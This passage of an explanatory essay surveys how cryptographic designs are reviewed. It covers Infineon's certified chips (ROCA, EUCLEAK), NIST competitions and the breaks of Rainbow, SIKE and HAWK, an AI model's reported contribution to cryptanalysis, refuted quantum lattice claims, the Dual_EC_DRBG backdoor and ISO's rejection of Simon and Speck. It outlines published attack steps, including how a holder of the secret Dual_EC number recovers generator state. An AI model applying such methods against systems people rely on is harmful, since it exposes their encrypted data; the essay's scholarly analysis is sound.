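A narrow remit explains why the Skipjack review did not deal with Blaze's attack, but it does not explain ROCA or EUCLEAK. In 2015 BSI certified one of Infineon's chips together with version 1.02.013 of its RSA and elliptic-curve libraries. Nemec and colleagues traced ROCA to what was probably this version of the RSA library, and Roche lists the same version of the elliptic-curve library as vulnerable to EUCLEAK. A single certificate therefore seems to have covered code with both flaws.

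The evaluators may have had too little access. Nemec and colleagues write that Infineon supplied the RSA library without its source code even for certification, though the report they cite may describe what customers received rather than what the laboratory saw. Without the source code, an evaluator should still have been able to detect the form of the primes by testing a large sample of them, which required no special equipment. A published method for smart cards that looks similar to Infineon's avoids the weakness by choosing a new random value where Infineon always used 65537.

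The laboratories' failure to find EUCLEAK is easier to excuse. Roche worked on it for about two years, and one of his first attacks failed. He believed that nobody had previously shown such a leak in this version of the algorithm, although researchers had found leaks in a related one. A laboratory has to examine a whole chip and can't spend two years on one routine. Many of the 77 reports also concerned the same chip or the same library, so a later evaluator could easily have assumed that an earlier one had checked the arithmetic.

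A more general problem is that manufacturers want certificates quickly and laboratories depend on manufacturers for their income. A laboratory that finds a flaw mainly delays its customer, whereas academics and independent testers gain a reputation by finding flaws. There is no evidence that these incentives affected Infineon's evaluations. Nemec and colleagues also criticised the scoring system, because an attack counts as harder if the attacker first has to obtain a secret design. A manufacturer can therefore improve its score by hiding its work.

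BSI responded to EUCLEAK with a public post six days after Roche's paper appeared, while Infineon had made no public statement by March 2025. A certificate means only that a competent laboratory, working within limits, did not find an attack below a certain level of difficulty, not that the chip is free of flaws. But buyers may expect more, and a reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *YubiKey Side-Channel Attack* (2024) wrote that the case undermined trust in the evaluation process as well as in Infineon.

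Open code can contain similar mistakes. Nemec and colleagues mention a bug in Debian, an open-source operating system, that also made keys predictable. The fairest comparison would count the flaws that each kind of review catches before a product goes on sale. Laboratories may well have caught many in Infineon's chips, but they cannot publish their findings, so outsiders know only about the flaws the laboratories missed.

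## Public competitions for new standards

Public competitions leave a much fuller record than confidential reviews. NIST has used them since 1997 to choose several standards, and anyone can look up which designs failed, who broke them and how long it took.

### How NIST chooses a standard

A competition usually runs like this:

1. NIST drafts its requirements, asks for comments, and then invites submissions from anyone in the world.
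2. Each team hands in a complete design with working code, the reasons for its choices and its own estimate of the best attacks. NIST posts all of this online.
3. Anyone may attack the designs. Researchers publish their results in papers, at conferences and on a public mailing list, where the designers can answer.
4. After a year or more, NIST drops some candidates and explains its reasons in a report. The remaining teams may adjust their designs before the next round.
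5. NIST picks one or more winners, publishes a draft standard for comment and then issues the final version.

IBM had withheld the reasons for its design of DES, so the second step addressed one of the main complaints about that standard. NIST staff still choose the winners, and the agency does not hold a competition for every standard. It held none before adopting Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that cryptographers later distrusted.

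The first competition, for the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), opened in 1997. NIST presented fifteen candidates in August 1998. One was MAGENTA from Deutsche Telekom. Outsiders had broken the company's secret algorithm COMP128 that April. Biham, Shamir, Schneier and others found an attack on MAGENTA during the conference where its designers presented it. Researchers also found serious weaknesses in other candidates, including LOKI97 and FROG, before NIST cut the field to five in 1999. In October 2000, NIST chose Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen.

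AES has held up very well. A 2011 attack on the full cipher with a 128-bit key takes about 2^126 steps, a quarter of the work of a brute-force search, and is useless in practice.

### Sixty-nine post-quantum submissions

In December 2016 NIST asked for public-key schemes that would resist quantum computers, and a year later it accepted 69 submissions as complete. Some relied on lattices, others on error-correcting codes, quadratic equations or elliptic curves. Cryptanalysts had more than four times as many designs to study as in the AES competition, and much of the mathematics was newer.

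*Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (2023), by Daniel Bernstein, counts a submission as broken if its smallest version is known to be easier to break than AES with a 128-bit key. By that measure, researchers had broken 48% of the 69 submissions by 2023, including 25% of those still unbroken when the first round ended in January 2019. These percentages imply that researchers broke 21 submissions in the first round and 12 later.

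Bernstein also found that 36% of the submissions NIST selected for the second round had failed, a higher rate than among all submissions that were unbroken at the time of selection. Cryptanalysts tend to work on the candidates still in the competition, so the rejected ones may have weaknesses that nobody has looked for, and the higher rate does not necessarily mean that NIST chose badly. Bernstein had competing submissions and has often criticised NIST, but others can check his count against the published attacks.

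NIST announced its first winners in July 2022 and published three standards in 2024. Two of them, ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for signatures, rely on lattices. The third, SLH-DSA, relies only on hash functions. In 2025 NIST selected HQC, which uses error-correcting codes, as a backup for ML-KEM.

### The fall of Rainbow and SIKE

Rainbow, a signature scheme from 2005, was one of three signature finalists. In its smallest version, the public key was a set of 64 quadratic equations with 100 unknowns, in a number system with 16 elements. To sign a message, the owner found values for the unknowns that produced the message's hash. Finding such values is normally very hard, but the owner had built the equations around a hidden set of solutions that made it easy.

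In February 2022 Ward Beullens of IBM Research showed how to find that set:

1. The attacker picks random values for the unknowns and uses them to derive 64 linear equations from the public key.
2. With a probability of about 1 in 16, one of the hidden solutions satisfies all of these equations.
3. He uses the linear equations to eliminate 64 of the unknowns. This leaves quadratic equations with only 36, which a laptop can solve in a few hours.
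4. If he finds nothing, he starts again with new values. One hidden solution is enough to recover the rest of the key quickly.

The attack on Rainbow took an average of 53 hours on a laptop. It still could not feasibly break larger versions, but those were too cumbersome to compete.

Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven broke SIKE five months later. SIKE was based on a key exchange from 2011 in which two people each take a secret walk from one elliptic curve to another. Each publishes the final curve and where the walk carries certain points. The other person needs this extra information to complete the exchange. Castryck and Decru used it to recover the walk a few steps at a time, testing each guess with a theorem that Ernst Kani published in 1997. A two-dimensional object that they build from the curves splits into two separate curves if the guess is right and almost never does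 otherwise.

Their program broke the smallest version of SIKE in about an hour on a single processor core. They posted the attack on 30 July 2022, less than four weeks after NIST had advanced SIKE to a fourth round. The attack used points that had been public for 11 years and a theorem that had been public for 25, but few people knew both subjects. Google and Cloudflare had already tried SIKE on real web traffic in 2019. They had combined it with a conventional key exchange, so breaking SIKE alone did not expose that traffic.

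### HAWK's hidden grid

In 2022 NIST called for additional signature schemes. One submission was HAWK, whose signatures took only 555 bytes and whose calculations used only whole numbers. Its designers included Léo Ducas, who had helped complete the attack on GCHQ's Soliloquy.

HAWK disguises the simplest lattice, the grid of all whole-number points, by describing it in skewed coordinates. In a two-dimensional version, the secret key could be the rule that turns (x, y) into (2x + y, x + y). The squared length of the result is (2x + y)² + (x + y)², which expands to 5x² + 6xy + 2y², and the owner publishes only the expanded formula.

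1. The signer hashes the message to a string of bits, such as (1, 0), and halves it to get a target, (½, 0).
2. He needs a whole-number point close to the target, as measured by the public formula. Simple rounding gives (0, 0), which differs from the target by (½, 0) and scores 1.25.
3. The secret rule turns the target into (1, ½) on the plain grid, where rounding works well. He rounds to (1, 0) and undoes the rule, which gives (1, −1). This differs from the target by (−½, 1) and scores only 0.25.
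4. The recipient calculates the score with the public formula and accepts the signature if it is low enough.

In the real scheme, the signer chooses among nearby points at random so that the signatures do not reveal the secret rule. HAWK-512, the smaller of the two versions meant for use, has 1,024 dimensions. Working out the secret rule from the public formula is an example of the lattice isomorphism problem, which involves matching up two descriptions of the same lattice.

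### Three papers on HAWK in the summer of 2026

On 14 May 2026 NIST advanced HAWK to the third round with eight other candidates, none of which used lattices. Markku-Juhani Saarinen (2026), a cryptographer at Tampere University, quotes the agency's reasons in his talk *On AI & Cryptanalysis*. NIST liked HAWK's performance and encouraged further analysis of the problem its security depended on.

Dao (2026) submitted *Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK* on 21 June. HAWK's designers had claimed several properties beyond preventing forgery, including that a user could not make one signature fit two messages. Dao showed that a dishonest user could register a degenerate public key under which a signature of all zeros was valid for practically any message. The program that verified signatures hardly checked the key. The designers had relied on proofs that other researchers published in 2024,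 in which Dao found a missing case and three unstated assumptions.

Four days later, Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues (2026) posted a much more alarming paper, *Cryptanalysis of HAWK*. They described an attack for ordinary computers that would run in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows only as a fixed power of the key length. The attack repeatedly rewrites the public key in a random equivalent form until it finds one that is easy to solve. Its speed depends on how often easy forms occur, which Nelson and colleagues estimated from four unproven assumptions. They had not tested the assumptions and did not claim that HAWK was broken.

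Saarinen spent two days programming the attack with help from the AI models Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. On a toy version of size 8, 17 of 2,467 attempts succeeded. On size 16, none of 51 did. The second result means little, because 51 attempts are too few to detect a modest fall in the success rate. His stronger evidence was that a number-theoretic quantity governing how many attempts the attack needs rose by a factor of about 360 when the size doubled. The paper's estimate allowed for a factor of about eight.

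Nelson and colleagues conceded on 30 June that they had left many cases out of a count and that their attack did not appear to run in polynomial time. Saarinen published his own analysis on 5 July. By then, HAWK's designers had received a different attack that worked.

### The attack found with Claude Mythos Preview

The AI company Anthropic found this attack with its language model Claude Mythos Preview and shared it with the designers in June. It published the attack and announced it on NIST's mailing list on 28 July.

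The attack exploits a symmetry. Turning a square grid by 90 degrees moves every point onto another point and preserves all distances. In the skewed coordinates of the example above, the same turn becomes the rule (x, y) → (−3x − 2y, 5x + 3y). It leaves every score unchanged, but nobody would notice it from the public formula. The cryptographers Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had proved that an attacker who knew one more symmetry of HAWK's lattice could work with a lattice of about half as many dimensions, but they did not know how to find one.

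Mythos Preview found a way. It combined two well-known symmetries of HAWK's number system to build a second lattice from the public key, in which the missing symmetry appears as a shortest vector. For HAWK-512, the hardest remaining step is to find shortest vectors in 257 dimensions. The Hacker News gives the resulting changes in the estimated cost of an attack:

| Version | Earlier estimate | With the new attack |
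|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256, a practice target | 2^64 | 2^38 |
| HAWK-512 | 2^150 | 2^108 |
| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 | 2^182 |

Anthropic's program should recover a HAWK-256 key in about 3 hours 42 minutes on a 96-core server. The company described the attack as cutting HAWK's key strength in half, which is slightly imprecise. The attack halves the size of the lattice problem but reduces the exponents in the table by 28% to 41%.

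Attacking the two larger versions would still take far too much computation to be practical. But even NIST's lowest security level requires a scheme to be at least as hard to break as a key search on AES-128, which NIST estimates at about 2^143 operations. HAWK-512 no longer met that requirement. The designers confirmed the attack and withdrew HAWK on 29 July, the day after publication. They could have restored its security by doubling the parameters, but said this would make the scheme uncompetitive.

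Anthropic reported that finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in computing. Several copies of the model worked together. One rejected the decisive idea as infeasible, but another pursued it and eventually convinced the first. The researcher in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but was not a lattice specialist, and gave mostly organisational advice.

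### How much the model added

Cong Ling, a co-author of the failed June attack, wrote on NIST's mailing list that "AI has beaten humans at cryptanalysis". His group had published another approach to halving the dimension earlier that year, so he felt outpaced in both finding an attack and checking one.

HAWK's designers were more reserved. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers*, Ducas says that three or four earlier attacks had come very close, and van Gent says that his own lacked only one modest step. A human reached similar results later that week. The model therefore completed a line of attack that people had largely prepared, and may have done so only shortly before they would have. But it had little expert help, and public researchers had been able to study the scheme for more than three years.

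Alongside the first result, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had improved an attack on a version of AES-128 cut from ten rounds to seven. The older attack stores a large table of intermediate values and has to try 256 possibilities for one of them before it can use the table. The model found a fingerprint that is the same for all 256. The fingerprint takes longer to calculate, so the saving is not exactly 256-fold, and Anthropic estimates that the new attack is 200 to 800 times faster. It still requires about 2^105 messages chosen by the attacker, which makes it impractical.

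The model took about a week for this. Two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month and several hundred hours to become confident that the result was correct, partly because they first had to learn the subject. The attack requires 2^105 messages, so nobody can carry it out. According to The Hacker News, Anthropic ran the whole method only on a small imitation of AES with a 24-bit key, measured parts of it on the real cipher, and calculated the rest. The HAWK attack was much easier to check, because anyone can run the program and see whether the recovered key signs a message.

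Mythos Preview also found an attack on LEA, a cipher for small devices. It breaks 13 of the cipher's 24 rounds in under an hour, while earlier attacks on 13 rounds needed about 2^86 steps. Anthropic had studied this result for less time than the AES one but was more confident in it, because it could pick a random key and watch the attack recover that key.

### Chen's quantum algorithm

In open scrutiny, cryptographers also have to deal with claimed attacks that do not work. A false claim to have broken a sound standard could persuade governments and companies to delay adopting it or to switch to something worse.

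ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on variants of the learning with errors (LWE) problem. The attacker gets many linear equations that are each slightly wrong, and has to find the unknowns. Suppose the unknowns are 2 and 3 and the arithmetic is mod 17. An equation with coefficients 3 and 5 has the correct result 3 × 2 + 5 × 3 = 21, or 4 mod 17. The key's owner adds an error of 1 and publishes the coefficients with the result 5. Without the errors, anyone could find the unknowns by ordinary algebra.

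On 10 April 2024, Chen (2024) claimed in *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems* that a quantum computer could solve some forms of LWE in polynomial time. No previously known quantum algorithm for the related lattice problems was nearly as fast. Chen's conditions did not cover ML-KEM or ML-DSA, but if the algorithm was correct, experts could expect somebody to extend it.

Smart, a cryptographer but not an expert in quantum algorithms, worked out the consequences in public in *Implications of the Proposed Quantum Attack on LWE*. On 15 April he thought the attack should apply to BGV, a scheme for calculating with encrypted data. Two days later, after reading the paper more closely and corresponding with Chen, he concluded that it did not. The next day Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick independently found an error in the ninth step of the algorithm. Chen acknowledged the error overnight, thanked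 them, and wrote that he did not know how to fix it.

Another paper later tried to replace the faulty step. *So about that Quantum Lattice Thing* (Apon, 2025), published in October 2025, is a rebuttal of that paper.

### Simon's claim and its refutation

Daniel Simon, whose work in the 1990s inspired the quantum algorithm that can break RSA, made a claim similar to Chen's in August 2026. *A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem* (Simon, 2026) presented an algorithm that would also solve LWE and other lattice problems. The dihedral coset problem is to find a hidden number by combining many quantum samples, each labeled with a random number. Oded Regev had connected this problem to lattices more than twenty years earlier, but his method needed a subroutine that nobody knew how to build. Simon thought he could solve the problem without that subroutine.

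*Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026), by the security consultant Marin Ivezic, describes how specialists checked Simon's claim. Simon submitted his draft on 3 August, and specialists, including Bernstein, soon went through it with him in an online chat group. By 9 August they had confirmed gaps in the proofs of two lemmas. Simon posted a revision on 11 August, and the cryptographer Daniel Apon answered with a one-page counterexample the same night.

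The algorithm could still have worked despite the gap in its proof. On 15 August, Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry (2026) ruled this out in *The ePrint:2026/1591 Quantum Algorithm Does Not Solve DCP*. They proved that an algorithm of this type can learn almost nothing about the last bit of the hidden number unless it uses nearly all the digits of each label. Simon's algorithm effectively uses only the first third. Bernstein (2026) noted that the computation it needs, divided by its chance of success, is therefore at least 2^(n/9), which is exponential. Ragavan had previously helped with part of Simon's paper.

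Gupte and colleagues also published their proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Readers still have to check that the Lean statement describes Simon's algorithm correctly, but this takes much less work than checking the whole proof.

Simon has not withdrawn his paper. In August he admitted an error in one lemma and said he was evaluating the refutation. In *Rigorous Statements and Proofs of the Lemmas in Simon's Algorithm*, Guo and Yang (2026) restated and proved four of the lemmas, but pointed out that this does not establish that the algorithm is correct. According to Ivezic, Simon added a note about the refutation on 7 October and posted a new version the next day. Gupte and colleagues had not withdrawn their result as of 11 October. Their proof concerns the algorithm itself, so better proofs of the lemmas would not answer it. Simon would have to find a mistake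 in their argument or change the algorithm.

Public researchers found the decisive error in Nelson and colleagues' attack after five days, in Chen's after eight and in Simon's after twelve. Less dramatic mistakes can go uncorrected for much longer. The faulty proofs that Dao corrected had been in print for about two years, even though they concerned a candidate in the same competition.

### Late discoveries and scarce reviewers

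Rainbow was 17 years old when Beullens broke it, and the key exchange behind SIKE was 11 years old when it was broken. These failures are a serious objection to relying on competitions, because they show that a scheme can pass several rounds of public review and still fail completely. NIST has partly allowed for this risk by choosing winners based on different kinds of mathematics.

The length of time a scheme has been public is a poor measure of the scrutiny it has received. Few people can attack a given kind of scheme, they choose their own targets, and most have other work. Many of the 69 submissions received little attention. Bernstein argued in *Cryptographic competitions* (2020) that such contests reduce risk less than people assume, partly because they overload cryptanalysts and reward designers for making schemes fast. HAWK is an example of the pressure for speed. Ducas told Leiden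 University that the team had deliberately pushed the design towards maximum efficiency and "went one step too far".

Reviewers also don't read everything. Saarinen describes 80-page conference papers with 50 pages of proofs that the reviewers did not have to check. He expects conferences to start asking for proofs that a computer can verify.

Researchers working in public cannot always settle a question quickly. A 2026 paper suggested a much faster way to decrypt messages in Classic McEliece, a scheme based on error-correcting codes. Its authors could not test the full method even on small examples, and by August Saarinen had found no convincing evidence for or against it.

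AI models could ease the shortage of cryptanalysts. In July 2026, researchers from Anthropic and several universities released CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 tasks. According to The Hacker News, the five models they tested each broke between 65% and 86% of the easier schemes and between six and twelve schemes at full strength. But people have to check the models' claims, and Anthropic expects human researchers to become the bottleneck. Attacks that run from start to finish and proofs in Lean are especially useful because experts can check them in much less time.

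### Powerful models in few hands

Anyone can study the designs in an open competition, but some researchers can't afford the tools that others use. A university group would struggle to find $100,000 for a single attack. Some of the strongest models are also available only inside the companies that build them. Saarinen compares this to the American government's attempts to control cryptography in the 1990s and calls for powerful open models.

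His own work suggests that the gap is not yet decisive. Using AI tools available to outsiders, he refuted the June attack on HAWK and broke several public challenges based on small versions of McEliece. He broke three of these in minutes on a laptop, although they were nominally much harder than any that contestants had solved by the 2024 deadline.

Companies also decide who hears about an attack first. Before publishing the HAWK and AES results, Anthropic gave copies to the American government and industry partners. If a system is already in use, early notice can help an intelligence agency as well as the system's owners. HAWK was not in use, so the delay in publishing exposed nobody. Anthropic acknowledged that the field still has to decide what to do if a model breaks a cipher that people rely on.

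The company faced a milder version of this problem in November 2026, when an internal Claude model produced a new quantum attack on the kind of structured lattices used in ML-KEM and ML-DSA. IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* reports that on 16 November Anthropic showed the results to several cryptographers from what became the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 independent experts. The American government also received drafts before the public did.

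Rumours spread before the results were published. Knodel (2026) recounts in *How to Respond* that *Nature* published a speculative article about a cryptographic breakthrough on 26 November. Three days later, an Anthropic researcher posted a link to the review group's new website, where the group promised a statement without giving its subject. By then some people feared that AI had broken the encryption in everyday use.

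Anthropic published four papers on 30 November, and the review group released its assessment the same day. The new attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations to break even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, so it is far worse than existing attacks at the sizes people use. It would overtake them only if the individual blocks of the lattice were much larger, but the two standards keep the block size fixed and gain strength by using more blocks. The group advised organisations to keep adopting the standards, but to choose the highest security level they could and to make their systems easy to change.

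Anthropic itself said that the attack lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, whose structure GCHQ's attack on Soliloquy had also exploited.

Experts had two weeks between the first private copies and publication to check the result, so the public received the attack and an independent assessment together. GCHQ had taken far longer to reveal its own attack. But even a short embargo had a drawback. According to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), the applied cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who had an advance copy, publicly reassured cryptocurrency owners before the details were out. He later asked why Anthropic had left this to people like him.

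## Dual_EC_DRBG, a published standard that was not corrected

Researchers broke Rainbow and SIKE while NIST was still considering them. Warnings had much less effect on Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that NIST standardised in 2006 without a competition. Two Microsoft researchers publicly described a possible backdoor in 2007, but NIST did not advise against using the generator until 2013, after press reports about the NSA.

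### What a random number generator does

Cryptographic software constantly needs unpredictable numbers. Some become secret keys, while others, called nonces, are sent unencrypted because they only have to be different each time. A computer can collect only a little physical randomness, so it uses a pseudorandom number generator to stretch this into as many numbers as it needs. The generator keeps a secret number, called its state, and uses it to calculate each output and the next state.

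The calculation always follows the same rules, so anyone who learns the state can predict every later output, including keys. An eavesdropper sees some of the output in the nonces. A secure generator must therefore make it infeasible to work out the state from the output.

### The number that links P and Q

Dual_EC_DRBG works with points on an elliptic curve. A rule for adding points makes it possible to add a point Q to itself s times, which gives sQ. This is quick even for an enormous s, but nobody knows a practical way to find s from Q and sQ on a suitable curve. The standard specifies two points, P and Q. In the basic version, a generator with state s does the following:

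1. It calculates sQ and takes the x-coordinate, which has 256 bits. It drops the first 16 bits and outputs the other 240, or 30 bytes.
2. It calculates sP, and the x-coordinate becomes the new state.

In their 2007 slides, Shumow and Ferguson, in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90 Dual Ec Prng*, pointed out that there must be a number, here called d, for which P = dQ. Working out d from P and Q would take about 2^128 steps. But whoever chose the points could have picked d first and multiplied Q by it to get P. Someone who knows d can attack the generator like this:

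1. He takes 30 bytes of output and tries all 65,536 possibilities for the missing 16 bits.
2. About half of these give the x-coordinate of a point on the curve. For the correct one, the point is sQ, or its mirror image, which works just as well.
3. He multiplies each point by d. Since d × sQ = s × dQ = sP, the correct point gives him the new state.
4. He calculates the next output from each candidate state and compares it with two more bytes that he has intercepted. This usually leaves only one or two candidates.

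In total he needs 32 bytes of output, according to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*, a website by several of the generator's critics.

A small curve shows the calculation when no bits are missing from the output. On y² = x³ + 2x + 2 modulo 17, let Q = (5, 1) and d = 3, so P = 3Q = (10, 6). If the state is 6, the generator outputs 16, the x-coordinate of 6Q. The attacker finds the two points with this x-coordinate, (16, 13) and (16, 4), and multiplies them by 3 to get (5, 16) and (5, 1). Both have x-coordinate 5, so the new state is 5, and the attacker can predict the next two outputs, 9 and 10.

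### Warnings before the standard appeared

In *Dual EC*, Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) traced the generator's history, partly from documents that NIST had to release under freedom of information law. NIST's publications at the time did not mention that the NSA had supplied the generator. In 2003, 19 of the 24 countries that voted at ISO, the international standards organisation, approved a draft on random numbers that did not include the generator. The American delegation objected to the whole document and submitted a 153-page replacement that contained Dual_EC_DRBG, with its P and Q. ISO adopted the generator in 2005.

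In October 2004 John Kelsey of NIST asked Don Johnson, who had presented the generator at a workshop, where Q came from. Johnson replied that Q was in essence the public key for a random private key. Anyone who kept that private key could break the generator. Johnson added that Q could also be generated in a way that avoided this risk, but that the NSA had "kyboshed" the idea and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. Ten years later, Kelsey wrote that he had not understood at the time why this was significant.

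Daniel Brown and Scott Vanstone of the Canadian company Certicom described the attack, and ways to prevent it, in a patent application in January 2005. The application became public in July 2006 but went largely unnoticed until December 2013. According to Kelsey, Niels Ferguson also reported the attack to the American standards committee in 2005. The NSA answered that it had generated P and Q "in a secure, classified way" and wanted devices that already used them to qualify for certification.

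NIST responded by adding an appendix on how users could generate their own points. But it recommended against doing so and would not certify products that used other points.

In March 2006 the Norwegian cryptographer Kristian Gjøsteen told NIST that the output was biased, meaning it was measurably different from random bits. Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko improved his attack in May. Cutting many more bits from the output would have removed the bias and, as became clear later, the possible backdoor. NIST published the standard in June without fixing either problem.

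### Six years in use after the public warning

Shumow and Ferguson presented the attack at a major cryptography conference in August 2007. That November, Schneier (2007) advised readers of *The Strange Story of Dual_EC_DRBG* not to use the generator under any circumstances. NIST wrote to him that it was not withdrawing the algorithm because it had no evidence that anyone had the secret number or ever would.

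Bernstein and colleagues recall that most academics then lost interest in the generator. It was thousands of times slower than the alternatives, so they assumed no one would use it. But more than 50 certified cryptographic modules included it, and it was the default in some versions of BSAFE, a software library that RSA Security sold to other manufacturers.

In September 2013 the *New York Times*, ProPublica and the *Guardian* reported on NSA documents leaked by the former contractor Edward Snowden. According to the *Times*, classified memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. In December Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million in a deal that made Dual_EC_DRBG the default.

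Bernstein and his co-authors then joined other researchers to test whether the attack worked on TLS connections to websites. They did not know d for the official points, so they put their own P and Q into four software libraries. Their cluster of 16 processors needed at most the following times to recover the state:

| Library | Time |
|---|---|
| BSAFE for C | 2 seconds |
| BSAFE for Java | 64 minutes |
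| Microsoft SChannel | 1 to 3 hours |
| OpenSSL, after fixing a bug | 1 second to 83 minutes, or longer if the attacker knows less about the server |

The attack times depended mainly on how much output a server sent unencrypted. BSAFE for C revealed a complete 30-byte block, while the Java version revealed only 28 bytes, which left the attacker another 16 bits to guess. Dual_EC_DRBG did not work at all in OpenSSL because of a bug, although the library had passed NIST's certification. Probably nobody had ever used it there.

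Public researchers also overlooked a change that NIST made to the generator in March 2007. In the original version, software could mix extra data, such as the time, into the state before calculating the next one. When it did, an attacker who had seen 30 bytes of output or less could not calculate the new state. The revised version updated the state once more before mixing in the extra data, so the attack worked again. The official reason for the change was to protect earlier output if somebody stole the state, but a simpler change would have done this better. Project Bullrun reports that Tanja Lange noticed the revision in January 2014.

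In May 2014 Dickie George, who had also defended the NSA's work on DES, said the agency had wanted the generator for its own use and had expected nobody else to choose anything so slow. He also said that no critic had managed to carry out the attack with their own points, although Bernstein and his colleagues had posted their results the month before. George's account does not explain why the NSA stopped Johnson from discussing a safer Q, or why it paid RSA Security. The evidence for a deliberate backdoor is strong, but it is circumstantial because nobody outside the agency has seen the secret number.

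### What NIST's advisers found

NIST asked its main advisory committee, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, to investigate, and the committee recruited seven outside experts, including Ronald Rivest, a co-inventor of RSA. The committee's report, *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), includes each expert's assessment.

Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, concluded that NIST had "deferred extensively to NSA" over both the bias and the possible backdoor. NIST had no specialist in elliptic curves on its staff at the time. In an early draft, Kelsey wrote that he had reached the limit of his competence and asked for help, including from "the NSA guys". NIST staff told the experts that they had asked whether they thought there was a backdoor, when they should have asked whether to standardise an algorithm that could have one.

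Steven Lipner of Microsoft criticised NIST's record-keeping. Staff had handled objections informally, so it was hard to tell later what they had decided and why. He saw no clear signs that NIST or the NSA had deliberately undermined the algorithm, whereas Felten considered an NSA backdoor highly likely. The experts could judge NIST's mistakes much better than the NSA's intentions, because the NSA sent nobody to their meeting and was still reviewing its correspondence with NIST for release.

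### The replaced constant in Juniper's routers

Felten also warned that a manufacturer, or a malicious insider there, could create a backdoor by substituting other points. Something similar had already happened at Juniper Networks, which announced in December 2015 that unknown attackers had added code to ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen routers. Companies use these routers for encrypted connections between sites.

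*A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues, 2016) describes two changes that attackers made to the software in Juniper's routers. One let them log in as administrators. The other replaced Q, which let them decrypt traffic just by recording it. They made this second change in 2012, and it went undetected for about three years. It required replacing only a few constants, and the new Q looked as random as any other point. According to CIO, a trade magazine, Juniper's patch restored the old Q, so the repaired routers still contained a generator that NIST had withdrawn.

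The Juniper attack is a good argument against such backdoors even for people who trust the NSA. The agency may have been the only one able to exploit its own Q, but anyone who could change Q could take over the backdoor.

### A public design with unexplained constants

The design of Dual_EC_DRBG was public, including the points P and Q, and outsiders had found the weakness by 2005. But the NSA kept the origin of the points secret. Outsiders could prove that a backdoor was possible, but not that anyone had the number needed to use it, and NIST treated this lack of proof as a reason to keep the generator. Nobody with authority over the standard had to give the critics a satisfactory answer. NIST could have generated a new Q or dropped the generator without the NSA's help.

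The S-boxes of DES had aroused the same suspicion, but their hidden purpose was to protect users. Researchers learned this by rediscovering the attack that IBM had guarded against. They can't check Q this way because computing d is infeasible. If designers withhold their reasons, outsiders may be unable to tell a protective choice from a harmful one, even when the design is published.

One solution is to publish a short text, called a seed, and derive Q from its hash. Anyone can repeat the calculation, and the designer has no practical way to find a seed that gives a Q with a known link to P. But this does not remove every doubt. The NSA supplied the seeds for the elliptic curves in NIST's signature standard, and NIST confirmed that the curves follow from them. Felten pointed out that if the agency secretly knew how to break one curve in a million, it could have found one by trying about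 a million seeds. NIST could not say how many seeds the NSA had tried. However, nobody has publicly identified a class of weak curves large enough for such a search to succeed.

### What NIST changed

According to a timetable by Kelsey (2015), NIST told the public to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG in the autumn of 2013 and reopened the standard for comment. In February 2014 it published a draft description of how it develops cryptographic standards, its first attempt to write the process down. It withdrew the generator the same year.

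NIST also told the experts that it would now name the NSA as a contributor or author where applicable, and it had since hired a specialist in elliptic curves. The NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology recommended that NIST recruit more experts, hold open competitions where appropriate, and be ready to reject the NSA's advice. NIST (2015) responded with a report on how it would improve its approach.

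These changes address most of the failures that the experts identified. If NIST had named the NSA as an author in 2006, readers would have known whom to ask about Q. However, the NSA could have declined to answer, and the law still required NIST to consult the NSA at the time of the review.

### Simon and Speck

The NSA published two ciphers for small devices, Simon and Speck, in 2013 and soon proposed them to ISO. Outsiders could study both designs, but the agency did not publish the usual security rationale, which explains the designers' choices and lists the attacks they have tried. *ISO Rejects NSA Encryption Algorithms* (Schneier, 2017) quotes a Reuters report on the distrust among experts, who knew from the Snowden documents that the NSA had sought money to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems".

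Ashur and Luykx, two of the experts involved, recounted the process in a talk, *An Account of the ISO/IEC Standardization of Simon and Speck*, which begins with Dual_EC_DRBG. Both are very critical of the NSA, so their account gives only one side. The main technical dispute was over the number of rounds. In 2017, four years after releasing the ciphers, the NSA released a rationale claiming that at least 25% of the rounds in every version were beyond the reach of known attacks. ISO experts combined the figures in the document and got no more than about 18% for any version of Speck and less than 25% for several versions of Simon. The designers replied that the experts had misread and halved a deliberately cautious estimate for Simon.

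The experts also asked whether the NSA had known in 2013 of all the attacks that academics later published, and whether it knew of any others. The designers refused to answer either question.

They made concessions and dropped the versions with smaller blocks. But they needed the support of about two thirds of the countries that voted for or against, and the votes in the three ballots were 15 to 8, 15 to 7 and 14 to 8. The second ballot passed the threshold, but the committee decided that serious objections remained. In April 2018, eight of the 16 countries at a meeting voted to cancel the project, four to continue, and four abstained.

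The committee stressed that its decision was not a judgment of the ciphers' security. *Two NSA Algorithms Rejected by the ISO* (Schneier, 2018) doubted that they contained backdoors, so ISO may well have rejected two sound designs. The NSA could have made this less likely by explaining its choices, though a full explanation might have revealed attacks it wanted to keep secret. ISO had adopted Dual_EC_DRBG in 2005 without learning where Q came from, and by 2018 many delegates were no longer willing to take the NSA's reasons on trust.

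## What the cases have in common and where they differ

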